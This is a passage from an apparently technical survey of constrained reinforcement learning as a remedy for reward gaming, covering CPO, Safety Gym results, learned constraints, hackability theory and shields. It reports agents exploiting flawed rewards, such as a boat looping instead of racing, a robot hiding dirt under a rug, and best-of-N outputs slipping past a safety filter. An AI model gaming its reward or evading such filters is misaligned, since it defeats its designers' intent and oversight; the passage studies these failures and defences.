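C(new π) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the largest allowed change in the policy, measured as an average divergence between the old and new action probabilities, and γ is the discount factor. ε is the most that the new policy's actions are expected to change the future cost in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the cost can exceed its limit by up to about 1,400ε. This guarantee is too loose to offer much protection by itself, so in practice CPO depends on small steps and accurate estimates.

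In the experiments, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower area, or earned it for collecting apples but had to avoid bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit. A Lagrangian method with otherwise equivalent updates usually brought the cost close to the limit eventually, but often over- or under-corrected along the way.

In one of its failures, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. Its cost then shot up because the multiplier had adapted to a slow robot and didn't rise quickly enough. An agent that discovers a way to game the reward late in training would create the same problem, because the multiplier would reflect the costs of its old behaviour. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the simplest robot within the limit, but starting that high could greatly reduce the reward.

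Achiam and colleagues also trained the four-legged robot with fixed penalty weights. At a weight of 1, the robot earned reward but incurred very high costs, and at 5 it avoided costs but never learned to earn reward. CPO found a workable trade-off without a manual search for a weight between those values.

### What Safety Gym measured in 2019

Safety Gym gave researchers a common test for these methods. Ray and colleagues combined three simulated robots (a simple point, a car and a four-legged machine called Doggo) with three tasks: reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box. Each combination has two levels with hazards, which makes 18 constrained environments. The hazards include forbidden areas, fragile vases and moving objects, and their layout changes every episode. The agent incurs a cost of 1 for every unsafe step. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the cost limit was 25, so an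 agent could be unsafe for 2.5 percent of its steps.

Ray and colleagues trained agents using two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, each with and without a Lagrange multiplier, and compared them with CPO. PPO and TRPO both restrict how much the policy changes in one update. They ran each method three times per environment from different random starting points. Scores are relative to unconstrained PPO, which gets 1 on every measure. "Violation" is the cost above the limit at the end of training, and "cost rate" covers all the cost incurred during training.

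| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

If PPO incurred 125 unsafe steps per episode in an environment, a violation of 0.026 would mean 27.6 unsafe steps and CPO's 0.593 would mean about 84. The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but gave up between two-thirds and three-quarters of the return. CPO kept more than twice as much return as either of them but missed the limit by a wide margin. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that meets it, so they don't count the extra return in CPO's favour.

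This reversed the 2017 result. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors and infer that the new environments were harder than the ones Achiam and colleagues had used. Ray and colleagues also left out the original CPO's learned predictor of unsafe states, which added a safety margin to the cost. They tuned every method by hand and warn that the scores don't show the best each method could do.

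The lost return has two possible causes. Part of PPO's return came from unsafe routes, and no method could keep that part while obeying the limit. A better algorithm might have earned the rest of it safely. The averages can't separate the two causes, but the results for individual robots help separate them. TRPO-Lagrangian kept 0.565 of PPO's return on the point robot but only 0.054 on Doggo, where PPO-Lagrangian kept 0.0. Unconstrained PPO had taught Doggo to walk and do its tasks. Doggo's violations were also only about 0.02 for both constrained methods, so some of the compliance in the overall averages comes from robots that accomplished almost nothing.

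The cost rate measures how much unsafe behaviour occurred during training, which matters if training takes place in the real world. But Ray and colleagues point out that a run that swings between safe and unsafe policies can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

### Oscillation and overshoot in later algorithms

The multiplier update resembles a feedback controller in control engineering. Such a controller can respond to the present error (a proportional term), the sum of past errors (an integral term) or how fast the error is changing (a derivative term). Sootla and colleagues explain that an ordinary Lagrange multiplier uses only the integral term. Past errors keep pushing the multiplier in one direction after the present error has shrunk, which can cause oscillation. PID-Lagrangian methods add the other two terms, so the multiplier reacts as soon as the cost jumps and eases off as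 the cost falls.

In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended Safety Gym and compared 16 algorithms across 54 environments. During training, PPO-Lagrangian swung further from the limit in both directions than CPO did. A PID version earned similar rewards to PPO-Lagrangian and was strongly unsafe less often.

Their results for the trained policies are less favourable to it. The published figures cover 20 navigation tasks with random layouts and 6 velocity tasks, in which robots earn reward for moving fast but must stay within a speed limit. The table counts the tasks in which each algorithm's average cost was within the limit. The last column averages the rewards on the navigation tasks, again scaled so that PPO's reward is 1.

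| Algorithm | Navigation tasks within limit | Velocity tasks within limit | Navigation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 of 20 | 5 of 6 | 0.36 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 of 20 | 4 of 6 | 0.64 |
| PID version of PPO-Lagrangian | 9 of 20 | 6 of 6 | 0.30 |
| CPO | 8 of 20 | 6 of 6 | 0.67 |

Some of the failures are slight, such as a cost 5 percent above the limit, but in others the cost is two or three times the limit. The PID version did well on the velocity tasks, but on the navigation tasks it met the limit less often than plain PPO-Lagrangian and earned slightly less reward. Steadier training evidently didn't ensure that the final policy met the limit.

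On the velocity tasks, constraints worked much as intended. PPO-Lagrangian cut costs by 98 percent and lost 45 percent of the reward. The robot controls its own speed and can measure it at every step, whereas a navigating robot faces a new arrangement of obstacles in each episode.

Results for the Doggo robot also improved on some tasks. When it had to push a box, TRPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit and kept 0.53 of PPO's reward, although no method did well at pressing buttons. The robots and software had changed since 2019, so better algorithms may not explain all of the improvement.

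Sootla and colleagues took another approach to overshoot. They had noticed that training with a strict cost limit tends to produce smaller bursts of unsafe behaviour, so they start with one and loosen it towards the intended limit, tightening it again if costs rise too far. Their experiments suggest that this makes training safer, though the agent still has to experience some unsafe events to learn about them.

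### Limits of zero

A designer who wants to stop an exploit altogether will often want a limit of zero, but the multiplier update is badly suited to that. Cost can't be negative, so with d = 0, C − d is never below zero and the multiplier can never fall. Every accident during exploration raises it permanently. In the boat race, the boat would start finishing its races once the multiplier passed 2, but the five collisions in each race would keep raising the multiplier until it passed 20 and the boat stopped moving.

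In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) set a limit of zero unsafe steps on six box-pushing tasks based on Safety Gym. PPO-Lagrangian got the box to the goal in at most 3 percent of attempts and TRPO-Lagrangian in at most 11 percent, and neither reliably met the limit. CPO succeeded in up to 83 percent of attempts but averaged between 5 and 42 unsafe steps per episode.

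In the boat race, idling is the only policy without collisions, so no algorithm could do better. For the box-pushing tasks, however, Yang and colleagues found a better method. A learning agent chooses only where the robot should go next, and a separate planner finds a path that avoids the obstacles. This method succeeded in 55 to 88 percent of attempts, with an average cost below 0.5 in every task. The Lagrangian agents had therefore failed at tasks that were possible under the cost limit, so the limit alone doesn't explain their low return.

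The planner had an advantage over the other methods because Yang and colleagues specified which objects were obstacles, gave it noisy measurements of their positions and assumed that the obstacles would not move. They also repeated the comparison on a real robot arm, testing the planner against TRPO-Lagrangian. Both methods incurred no costs in ten attempts, but the planner delivered the box eight times and TRPO-Lagrangian never did.

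### Constraints in place of hand-tuned rewards

Safety Gym's designers knew the hazards in advance and used constraints to make exploration safer. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) used constraints to get a video-game character to behave as its designer intends, a problem closer to reward gaming. The work came out of the game company Ubisoft's research group and was first released in 2021. The character had to reach a goal in an arena, and the designer also cared how it got there.

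The first experiments used fixed penalties. Each requirement had seven possible weights, and an agent was trained with every combination. When the only requirement was to look at a marker 90 percent of the time, all seven agents met it and many also navigated well. When agents also had to stay out of lava 99 percent of the time, only 2 of 49 met both requirements and navigated well. With a third requirement, to avoid running low on energy, none of the 343 agents succeeded.

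For the constrained version, each cost function simply recorded whether an event was happening. The average cost was then the share of time the event took up, and the designer could write the limits as percentages. The full set had five:

| Event | Largest share of time |
|---|---|
| Not looking at the marker | 10% |
| Off the ground | 40% |
| In lava | 1% |
| Above the speed limit | 1% |
| Below the minimum energy level | 1% |

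Agents trained with any one of these constraints met it and reached the goal. Agents trained with all five at once met every constraint but failed completely at the task. They settled into a trivial behaviour, equivalent to idling in the boat race, that was hard to leave without breaking a constraint.

Part of the cause was that Roy and colleagues had made the multipliers and the weight on the main reward add up to 1, so when several constraints had large multipliers, little weight remained for the main reward. They did this because, in an ordinary Lagrangian method, the multiplier of a constraint that the agent can't yet meet keeps growing. When they used such a method and required a character never to touch the ground, which was impossible, the multiplier grew until learning collapsed. Performance didn't recover when they later replaced the constraint with a feasible one.

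They solved this with a sixth constraint, which required the agent to reach its goal in at least 99 percent of episodes. Missing this target raised the constraint's own multiplier, and the trained agents satisfied all the constraints and did the task. Agents learned even faster when that multiplier also increased the weight on the ordinary reward, which guided them towards the goal. The same method worked with four behavioural constraints in a much larger world with buildings, uneven ground and devices that threw the character into the air. Training there took up to 50 million steps.

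The comparison favours constraints, but the experiments differed in more than how the weights were set. The fixed-weight agents trained for 3 million steps each and didn't have to succeed in 99 percent of episodes, while the constrained agents in the five-constraint experiment trained for 10 million steps. Even so, the 343 fixed-weight runs used about a billion steps in total and produced no usable agent, although they had fewer requirements to meet. The five-constraint failure also shows that adaptive multipliers don't prevent an agent from giving up the task. Roy and colleagues fixed that by defining success explicitly, which is easy when the task is to reach a marked spot.

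In his doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) recommends constraints as the default way to specify what an agent should do. He concedes that training takes longer and that a designer can't conveniently express every behaviour as an event that either happens or doesn't. He argues that constraints reduce the risk of exploitative behaviour because they make designers specify their wishes more thoroughly. The game experiments did not test this claim, since they measured how often agents reached the goal and kept to their limits but did not count exploits that the designers had failed to list.

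## Exploits that satisfy the constraint

In a constraint-satisfying exploit, an agent games its reward while obeying every constraint its designer wrote. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that constrained methods prevent violations of the stated constraints but don't correct a reward that fails to capture the true objective.

A constraint violation is easier to notice than an exploit that satisfies the constraint, because the violation shows up in the recorded cost. Such an exploit can look like an acceptable trade-off. A boat that loses a few points by steering around its rivals has made a trade-off that its designer would probably approve. A boat that exploits the reward and never finishes the race can have the same score and collision count, so only the true objective distinguishes the two.

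The boat that finished nine races out of ten and looped in the tenth was a mild case of this exploit. Lowering its limit from 6 collisions to 5 stopped the looping, but only because looping caused more collisions than finishing did.

### A loop without collisions

Suppose the boat can also circle the lagoon slowly, waiting for a gap in the traffic before each turn. This loop earns 110 points without any collisions.

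| Behaviour | Points | Collisions | Points after a penalty of w per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing | 100 | 5 | 100 − 5w |
| Fast loop | 120 | 15 | 120 − 15w |
| Slow loop | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Idling | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fast loop is best when w is below about 0.67, and the slow loop is best at every higher weight. Finishing could beat the slow loop only if w were below −2, which would reward the boat with more than 2 points for each collision, and the fast loop would then earn even more. No weight makes finishing the best strategy, whereas the usable weights in the original race ran from 2 to 20.

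A limit on expected collisions does no better. With a limit of zero, the boat always loops slowly. With a limit of 6, it loops fast in 40 percent of races and slowly in the rest, averaging 114 points. The best policy never finishes a race, because replacing a finished race with a slow loop gains 10 points and avoids 5 collisions. Stricter kinds of constraint don't help either, because the slow loop has no collisions at any step of any race and so satisfies every limit on collisions.

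The training record would look excellent. As the designer raised the penalty weight from 0 to 5, collisions would drop from 15 to 0 while the score fell only from 120 to 110. The resulting boat would have a higher score and fewer collisions than one that raced as intended.

A different cost function could still work. The designer could assign a cost to hitting the same target twice, or require the boat to finish 99 percent of its races, much as Roy and colleagues required their game character to reach its goal. The cost for repeated hits works if the boat has no other way to collect points without racing. The finishing requirement is more robust, but it works only where the designer can measure success directly.

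### The vase that costs nothing

Some cost functions in Safety Gym omit collisions with objects in the scene. In the level 1 Goal task, a robot drives to a series of target positions and incurs a cost for entering hazardous areas. The scene also contains a fragile vase, but Ray and colleagues penalize the robot for touching or moving vases only at level 2. At level 1, a robot that knocked the vase aside in every episode would have the same recorded cost as one that drove around it. Level 1 of the box-pushing task also has a pillar that the robot can hit without incurring a cost.

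Hitting the vase is not reward gaming in itself, because the robot gains at most a shorter route and the benchmark's designers left out the cost on purpose. But an accidental omission would have the same effect. Safety Gym computes a separate cost for each kind of object the designer lists as unsafe, and none for other objects. A low violation score therefore shows that a robot avoided the listed hazards, and the level 1 scores don't measure broken vases.

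### The argument that constraints only move the problem

Ray and colleagues respond to an objection that covers both examples. A designer who uses constraints still has to write a reward function, and usually has to write cost functions as well. Mistakes in the cost functions could make the agent unsafe, so critics argue that constrained reinforcement learning is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". The alignment problem here is that of getting an agent to behave as its user intends. Applied to reward gaming, the argument has four premises:

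1. The exploit stays reachable, because the repair leaves the environment as it was.
2. An agent trained to maximize reward will use the exploit unless the designer charges for it or forbids it.
3. The cost function must therefore cover every variant of the exploit that pays better than the intended behaviour.
4. Designers can't list all of those variants.

If all four hold, a designer who failed to write a correct reward function will probably fail to write a complete cost function too.

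An objective-side repair, by definition, leaves the exploit reachable, but agents often fail to find it during training. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments by Pan and colleagues that trained agents on deliberately flawed rewards in nine settings. Reward gaming appeared in five of them. An agent that has not yet found an exploit may still find it with more training, and the change can be sudden. Skalse and colleagues describe training runs in which the proxy and true rewards rise together for a while, and then the true reward collapses as the proxy keeps climbing.

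The designer has to cover every profitable variant, but can ignore exploits that earn less than the intended behaviour. One well-chosen penalty can also cover many variants. A penalty for hitting the same targets again would cover the fast loop, the slow loop and any other loop through those targets, while a penalty for collisions covers only the exploits that happen to cause them.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that designers can't list the variants. The premise is false in a world small enough for a designer to work through every possible action, but plausible in a commercial video game or on a public road. Ray, Achiam and Amodei mainly dispute this premise, by proposing that designers don't have to write the list themselves.

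### Learning the "don'ts" from people

In their reply, Ray and colleagues point out that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn cost functions too. They also expect that separating the "dos" in the reward from the "don'ts" in the constraints gives the learning algorithm correct information about the problem, which should narrow its search and reduce the data it needs. The "don'ts" should also transfer between tasks. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, but a cost for hitting people is relevant whatever the robot is building. Their experiments did not test these conjectures.

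Constraints against general harms transfer between tasks better than constraints against exploits do. A rule against hitting people applies to almost any task, but a rule against circling in the lagoon applies to one race and may have no counterpart under a different reward.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning puts the reply into practice. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as using records of expert agents' behaviour to infer the implicit constraints they follow. An expert that passes up a large available reward was probably obeying a rule against taking it.

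Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm that needs the reward function, a simulator and expert demonstrations. A neural network, the classifier, estimates whether each action is permitted in each state. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

1. Train an agent to earn as much reward as possible while obeying the classifier's current prohibitions.
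2. Adjust the classifier so that it permits what the expert did and forbids what only the agent did.

An additional term favours the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the demonstrations.

One of their tests was designed to provoke reward hacking and closely resembles the grid version of the boat race by Leike and colleagues. Without constraints, the agent stepped back and forth on one tile and earned more than the expert, which drove laps. With the learned constraint, agents in five training runs performed as well as the expert, although nobody had written a rule against stepping back and forth. This is direct evidence that designers don't have to list exploits, at least when somebody can demonstrate the task.

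The result depends heavily on the demonstrations. An adapted imitation-learning method trained on the same demonstrations did equally well, so the constraint may not have been the main cause. The exploit was also easy to forbid, because it involved going backwards on the track, which the expert never does. The classifier evaluates each state-action pair without regard to earlier steps, and it has to permit whatever the expert did. This kind of constraint therefore could not rule out an exploit that consisted entirely of moves the expert also makes, repeated too often or in a different order.

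Anwar and colleagues tested transfer separately. They taught a simulated four-legged robot not to cross a boundary behind its starting point, then applied the learned constraint to the same robot with two legs disabled and to a simple point robot with a different reward. Both reached expert-level performance. Constraints learned by two comparison methods also prevented every violation, but the agents earned even less reward than agents trained without constraints, apparently because the constraints forbade too much. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated these transfer tests, and its method did slightly better than one competitor and far better than two others on both reward and violations.

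A boundary in space stays where it is when the robot or the reward changes. Anwar and colleagues showed that the constraint learned on the racetrack could stop reward gaming, but they did not test it with another agent or another reward. They showed transfer only with other learned constraints.

Learned constraints often forbid too much. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) explains that an algorithm comparing an agent with an expert has an incentive to forbid every place the expert did not visit. The experiments used a maze whose walls a robot could pass through for a penalty, and ten tasks with different destinations. A constraint learned from one task included imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and combining them also failed. The algorithm roughly recovered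 the real walls only when it learned a single constraint from all ten tasks together.

Kim and colleagues also prove conditions under which demonstrations identify a constraint exactly. There must be as many distinct expert policies as combinations of state and action, which means 100 policies in a world with 25 cells and four moves. Each policy must be optimal, and none may be a mixture of the others. Kim and colleagues consider these conditions too demanding and prove a weaker guarantee that, with enough tasks drawn at random from some source, the learner will be roughly as safe as the experts on average over new tasks from that source. An exploit that becomes worthwhile only under an unusual new reward could easily fall outside this guarantee.

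Even an accurately learned constraint may depend on whose behaviour it came from. If a driver never hits a tree, the demonstrations also contain no moments when the car was too close and too fast to stop. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that, under idealized conditions, the algorithm learns to avoid all situations from which a crash is inevitable. Which situations these are depends on the car's brakes and steering, so the learned constraint may be wrong for a different car. The successful transfers between robots don't necessarily conflict with this, since a slow robot can stop almost at the boundary.

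People can also correct a reward by comparing examples of behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a flawed proxy reward and add a learned correction to it. In each round they train an agent, pair its episodes with those of a reference policy, collect judgements of which episode in each pair is better, and fit the correction to those judgements. The correction mainly lowers the reward for steps the proxy overvalued. In one of the four test problems, the proxy rewards the average speed of traffic, and self-driving cars exploit it by blocking an on-ramp so that other cars cannot merge.

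Agents trained on the repaired rewards outperformed the reference policy in all four problems, again without anyone naming the exploit. But the judgements came from a simulation with access to the true objective, so the experiments show how well the method uses good judgements and leave open whether people would recognize the exploit in an episode. In a task that involved giving insulin to diabetes patients, training longer on the repaired reward eventually made performance worse again.

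Learned constraints can also be exploited. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied a procedure that generates N answers from a language model, discards those that a learned safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest score from a learned reward model. Some unsafe answers pass the filter. If the reward model tends to overrate those answers, generating more candidates makes the procedure more likely to return one. In a toy version, 1 percent of all candidates were unsafe but passed the filter. The procedure returned an unsafe answer 2.3 percent of the time with one candidate and 99.96 percent of the time with 8,192.

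With real language models and prompts that asked for harmful content, the effect was much smaller and depended on the reward model. With the same candidates and filter, one reward model raised the share of unsafe answers from 9.1 percent with one candidate to 13.4 percent with 256, while another lowered it to 6.8 percent. Wachi and colleagues did not train an agent, but an agent in the Atari game Road Runner learned to exploit the weaknesses of a blocker trained on human decisions. If a constraint is learned from people, the designer doesn't have to list exploits, but the agent can exploit any errors in the constraint that raise its reward.

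### When two reward functions can disagree

Skalse and colleagues give a mathematical account of how closely a proxy has to match the true objective. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ looks like an improvement under one function but is worse under the other. In the boat race, finishing and looping are such a pair. If no such pair exists, the functions are unhackable.

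In their example, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the robot earns points only for the attic, the two reward functions are hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. If it earns points for the attic and the bedroom, the functions are unhackable, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

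Even that case is no longer safe if the robot can act randomly. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner but earns 0 points. A robot that cleans only the attic, on a random half of days, is worth 0.5 and earns 0.5 points. The two functions therefore rank these robots in opposite orders.

Their main theorem generalizes this to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the set includes some policy along with every slight adjustment of that policy's action probabilities. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Examples include the set of all randomized policies, the set of policies that come close to the highest possible return, and the set of policies that are almost deterministic.

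Finite sets of policies are less restrictive. Skalse and colleagues presented a proof that, for any such set, there is a useful, unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true objective. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies are varied enough. Two policies, for instance, are too few, because if the true objective ranks one above the other, a proxy can only keep that order, reverse it or rank them equally.

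The theorem applies to penalized rewards because a reward minus a weighted cost is itself a reward function. Unless the penalized reward ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does, the two will disagree about some pair of policies. To rule out every such disagreement, the designer would need to know enough to write down the true objective. This formalizes the argument that constraints only shift reward gaming from one exploit to another.

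A constraint restricts the set of policies and leaves the reward alone. This is closer to the recommendation of Skalse and colleagues, who conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice requires limiting either the available policies or the optimization, and who mention constrained reinforcement learning as a possible alternative to plain reward maximization. But their theorem still applies under an ordinary cost limit. If one policy is strictly below the limit, so are all policies close enough to it, because a slight change in the action probabilities changes the expected cost only slightly. The permitted policies therefore still contain an open set. With a limit of 6 collisions, finishing and looping slowly are both permitted, and looping, the wrong one, still scores higher. A constraint solves the problem completely only if the proxy and the true objective rank the permitted policies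 the same way.

The theorem doesn't establish how much harm the remaining disagreements do. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts tiny disagreements as well as disastrous ones. It also counts policies that training is unlikely to find because they score badly on the proxy, even though they are excellent under the true objective. A penalty that removes the exploits that yield the most proxy reward can be well worth having even though the theorem still applies.

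### A cleaning robot whose cost function covers every exploit

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) presents a case in which the cost function exactly measures the gap between the proxy and the true objective. A robot has 40 steps to clean a grid of 25 cells, where four cells contain dirt and one holds a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin one unit at a time or cover dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, and the proxy reward is the increase in this count. The true reward is the number of units delivered to the bin.

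The robot incurs a cost of 1 each time it covers dirt, and another 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Every unit of dirt ends up in one of four ways:

| What happens to a unit of dirt | Proxy | True | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Covered with a rug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picked up but not delivered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the proxy equals the true reward plus the cost. Adding up the rows for all four units gives the same relation for the whole episode:

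proxy = true + cost

The relation holds for any policy. If the robot could be held to a cost of zero, the proxy and the true reward would be identical for every permitted policy. If the cost never exceeds K, the true reward is at least the proxy minus K. An idle robot also satisfies this bound, because its proxy reward, cost and true reward are all zero, so the relation prevents gaming but doesn't guarantee a clean floor.

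Osei did not train the version with a hard limit. The paper calls its method constrained reinforcement learning, but Osei used a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost. Since proxy = true + cost, subtracting 2 × cost from the proxy leaves true − cost. Over a whole episode, the robot therefore gains 1 point for each delivery and loses 1 for each unit that it covers or fails to deliver. The comparison is between the final policies of two robots, one trained without the penalty and one with it.

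| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-looking cells at the end | 23 | 23 |
| Units covered | 2 | 0 |
| Units delivered (true reward) | 0 | 2 |
| Total cost | 2 | 1 |

The sensor reading was the same for both robots, although one had delivered half of the dirt and the other none. Covering stopped completely. This is the favourable outcome for a repair to the objective, because the robot stopped using an exploit that was still available and did a substantial part of the real task.

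The remaining cost of 1 contradicts part of the paper's account. Osei writes that the final policy was free of both concealment and abandonment, and attributes the two undelivered units to inefficient movement. But the robot covered nothing, so the cost can only have come from a unit that it picked up and still held at the end. By the paper's own definition, the robot abandoned that unit, and it left the other on the floor. It may just have run out of time on the way to the bin, but the cost function doesn't distinguish that from never intending to deliver.

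The training set-up may also have made abandonment more attractive than the identity implies. The identity adds up rewards without discounting, but training discounted later rewards by 5 percent per step. Picking up dirt earns 1 point immediately, and a 2-point penalty that arrives at least 14 steps later counts for less than 1 point at the moment of pickup. The robot could therefore still gain by picking up dirt and never delivering it. Its input also lacked a clock, so it could not tell when the penalty was due. Covering dirt is penalized immediately, which may be why the penalty eliminated covering first.

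The figures for the robot without the penalty have a smaller inconsistency. The sensor starts at 20 and ends at 23, a gain of 3, but the paper's check of the identity lists a gain of 2. If this robot also ended the episode holding a unit of dirt, its proxy total and its cost would both be 3 and the identity would still hold.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty. Random exploration easily discovers covering, but seldom the full sequence of finding dirt, picking it up, carrying it to the bin and depositing it. Osei therefore generated 20 episodes of honest cleaning and drew half of every training batch from them. The robot without the penalty received no demonstrations and trained for 500 episodes instead of 800. Osei does not report a robot that had the demonstrations but no penalty. In an earlier version of the method, newer experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations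 in memory, and the robot's true reward fell back towards that of the unpenalized robot. This suggests that the penalty alone was not enough to sustain honest cleaning.

Both robots were also trained and tested on a single layout, and Osei does not claim that the repair would work on others. The identity holds on every layout, but it depends on features of this small world: the robot carries one unit at a time, and no action both helps and harms the true objective. Osei could write a complete cost function because there were only two ways to satisfy the sensor without delivering the dirt.

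## Shields, safety layers and learned blockers

A penalty makes an exploit less rewarding, but the agent can still use it. A designer who can't edit the environment can instead place a filter between the agent and the environment. The filter checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces unacceptable ones. A filter that blocks every move into the lagoon keeps the racing boat out just as a wall across the entrance would, without changing the game.

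Filtering is therefore the closest of the objective-side repairs to editing the environment. How well it works depends on how the filter separates good actions from bad. A shield relies on a model of the environment and a formal rule, a safety layer relies on predictions learned from data, and a learned blocker imitates a human overseer.

### Computing a shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted shields to reinforcement learning from earlier work on enforcing rules in running systems. Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve while trying to keep energy use low. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

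The designer writes these requirements in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The rule for the water level is

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

and the rule for closing the valve is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must then stay closed for two more steps. Computing the shield takes five steps:

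1. Translate the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that reads each observation and action and enters an error state when something breaks the rule.
2. Write a finite model, called an abstraction, of everything the environment might do. In the tank, up to 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open.
3. Combine the automaton and the abstraction into a game. The environment picks each observation, the system picks each action, and the system loses if it reaches the error state.
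4. Find the winning region, which contains every state from which the system can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does.
5. In each state, allow only the actions that lead to another state in the winning region.

The tank's game has 602 states, and the computation took less than a second. The result can be checked by hand. Once open, the valve can let in up to 6 litres before it may close again. Opening it at 94 litres could therefore bring the level to 100 and break the rule, so the shield blocks opening above 93. Once the valve is closed, the tank can lose up to 3 litres before the valve may reopen, so the shield keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres.

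Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield enforces the rule whenever the abstraction is correct, and that it interferes as little as possible. The shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, the action could lead to a violation that no later choice would rule out.

Temporal logic can also describe sequences of actions, which makes it useful against some kinds of reward gaming. For example, a shield could stop the boat from hitting a target again until it has passed the next checkpoint, whereas the classifier that Anwar and colleagues trained evaluated each move separately.

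### Before or after the agent chooses

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces any unsafe choice with a safe action, so it also works with an agent that no longer learns.

A post-posed shield replaces an agent's unsafe choices with safe ones, so the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from a choice it never carried out. One option is to credit the choice with the reward the substitute earned, but this gives the agent no reason to stop making unsafe choices. The other is to penalize the choice, though Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still make unsafe choices. Under either option, the shield has to stay on after training.

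In their experiments, the shielded agents obeyed their rules and performed at least as well as unshielded ones. An unshielded car learning to drive around a block was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. In a small grid world, the shielded agent reached the maximum reward, but an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe moves never did. In a larger grid, penalizing agents for choices the shield corrected led them to settle on a suboptimal route. Only one agent found the best route. It received no penalty for corrections and gave the shield a ranked list of three actions, from which the shield took the first safe one.

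### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if the abstraction includes everything the real environment can do. If a faulty pipe delivered 3 litres per second, the shield would still allow the valve to be opened at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow. The game that produces the shield counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the system, so the guarantee no longer applies once such behaviour occurs.

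A shield computed from a model of the environment may not block exploits that the model leaves out. This seriously limits its use against reward gaming, because exploits often rely on behaviour that the designers didn't know was possible. A designer who modelled hide-and-seek as people expect it to work would have left out box surfing, and the shield could have allowed the moves that led to it.

The abstraction doesn't have to be detailed, however. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) shows that a designer needs to know which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. If the rule only lists states to avoid, the abstraction can even include transitions that never occur. Extra transitions make the shield more cautious, but a missing one can make it unsafe.

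When some risk is unavoidable, designers can use probabilities. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and p(s′) is the lowest violation probability the agent could achieve from s′. The shield allows actions whose risk is at most a threshold, such as 5 percent over the next 15 steps. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky ones. A shield that looks only a few steps ahead can let an agent reach a state where every action is dangerous.

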